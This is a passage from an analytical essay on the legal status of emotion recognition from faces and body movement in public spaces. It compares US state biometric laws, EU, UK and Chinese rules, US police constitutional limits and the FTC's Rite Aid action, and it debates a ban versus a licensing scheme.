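The United States has no general federal law on emotion recognition, so what is legal depends on the state, who runs the camera and what happens after an alarm.

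Illinois has the best-known state law on biometrics. A private company needs written permission before it collects someone's biometric identifiers, and people can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless. The law covers only the identifiers it lists, which include scans of face geometry but not gait, so it may apply to software that measures faces but probably not to software that measures only skeletons. Even for faces, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that the law did not cover measurements that Meta could not use to identify anyone. The law also exempts government agencies, so it would not bind a public transport authority or the police.

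California's privacy law mentions gait, but only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. The four laws compared here differ widely in how they treat skeleton data from an unnamed passenger.

| Law | Must the data be able to identify someone? | Unidentified skeleton used to label an emotion |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, on the Commission's reading | Covered |
| GDPR and UK data protection law | Yes | Ordinary personal data, if the passenger is identifiable at all |
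| California privacy law | Yes, in use or intention | Probably not biometric |
| Illinois biometrics law | Yes, according to one appeals court | Probably outside the list |

American police face constitutional limits. People generally have no protected privacy in what they show in public, which helps any force that wants to analyse posture. The limits are stricter when police store what they record. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, who had used aircraft to record people's movements across the city and kept the footage for weeks. By analogy, police might lawfully score a person's mood once but might need a warrant to link months of scores.

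The police also need a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, before they may stop someone against her will. An officer may count nervous and evasive behaviour towards that suspicion, but an alarm that is right once in 556 times, as in the invented station, adds almost nothing to it. A court would have to know the system's precision to see that, and nobody has measured the precision of systems already on sale. Officers may still walk up to a flagged passenger and ask questions, because a voluntary conversation requires no suspicion.

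Regulators can act against companies that respond badly to false alarms. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The system had wrongly matched customers with suspected thieves, and staff had followed people, searched them or called the police. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this harm. A shop that confronted customers because software labelled them "suspicious" could face the same complaint.

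In China, the personal information law that took effect in 2021 limits image-collecting equipment in public places to what public security requires, and operators must put up clear signs. They may use the images for other purposes only with each person's separate consent. Read literally, this would forbid shopping centres from analysing customers' moods for marketing unless every customer agreed, although the AI Now Institute has reported that malls do analyse them. The same rule restricts the police much less, because assessing a suspect's state of mind can easily count as public security, even though police use is more likely to lead to a search or an arrest.

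### Should the law ban it in public places?

The EU came close to a wider ban. In 2021 its two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, said that using AI to infer emotions was "highly undesirable" and should be prohibited, except for certain health and research uses. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban that also covered policing and border control. The final Act kept only the ban in workplaces and education.

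This compromise is hard to defend on the Act's own reasoning. If an employer's power over a worker is a reason to forbid emotion recognition, the same reason applies to a police officer, who can detain anyone the software flags. If the science is too weak to judge an employee the company sees every day, it is weaker still for a stranger who is on camera for 16 seconds. A defender of the Act could answer that the stakes are different, because the police may be trying to save lives and an employer usually isn't, but that answer depends on the technology helping to save lives.

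In 2022 the Tony Blair Institute argued that governments should regulate how people use inferential technologies rather than ban them outright. The strength of this position is that the same software can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. In the invented station, welfare checks did more good than harm, while police stops with the same error rates did far more harm than good. A complete ban would prevent the stops, but it would also end the welfare checks and the trials that could show whether the technology works.

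Regulating the technology by how it is used requires someone to produce evidence and a regulator who can tell good evidence from bad. The US airport programme screened travellers for years before auditors found no valid evidence for most of the signs on its list. Rules on use are also easy to loosen later, as happened with the fare evasion data at Willesden Green.

Podoletz argues that police and security services should not use emotion recognition in public spaces at all, partly because the evidence that it is effective in policing is very weak. The research on accuracy supports her on this point, but this reason for a ban would no longer hold if a system passed a proper field test.

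Podoletz gives more weight to the intrusion into people's private lives and to the extension of police power from what people do to what they feel or intend. Better software would not answer either objection, and a system that reads feelings correctly would intrude more. Officers already watch how people stand and move, but this defence of the technology is weakest when police stop someone because of an inferred intention, before anybody has broken a law. Podoletz also fears that people in cities will regulate their behaviour to satisfy the cameras, though nobody seems to have measured this effect for emotion recognition.

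Her argument is harder to apply to suicide prevention. A camera that alerts staff when someone paces at the edge of a platform gives nobody more power to punish, and that person may be minutes from death. If the law banned every system that infers an emotion or intention, a court might have to decide whether this camera was illegal. The EU's workplace ban offers a model because it exempts systems that protect life and health, but not those that protect property. A similar exemption would have to limit the response to an alert as well as the system's purpose, because an alarm meant to start a conversation could otherwise bring armed officers.

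A ban with narrow exceptions and a licensing scheme with strict conditions could treat many systems alike. Under the PROBabLE Futures proposal, a high-risk system would be unlawful until an independent regulator approved it. If the regulator required a field test, no known system for detecting anger could pass today. If a system did pass, the licensing scheme would allow it, while a ban like the one Podoletz wants would still keep it out of public spaces.

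Either approach needs a way to catch operators who avoid the definition. A seller can rename an anger detector "behaviour analytics", and a security manager can ask a general model to find "people with clenched fists and a fast walk". An inspector could discover this only by seeing the instructions staff typed and what they did with the alerts. Axis and Verkada already log searches on their own products, so a legal duty to keep such logs and show them to a regulator would be technically simple to meet. In the EU, the logging rules for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.
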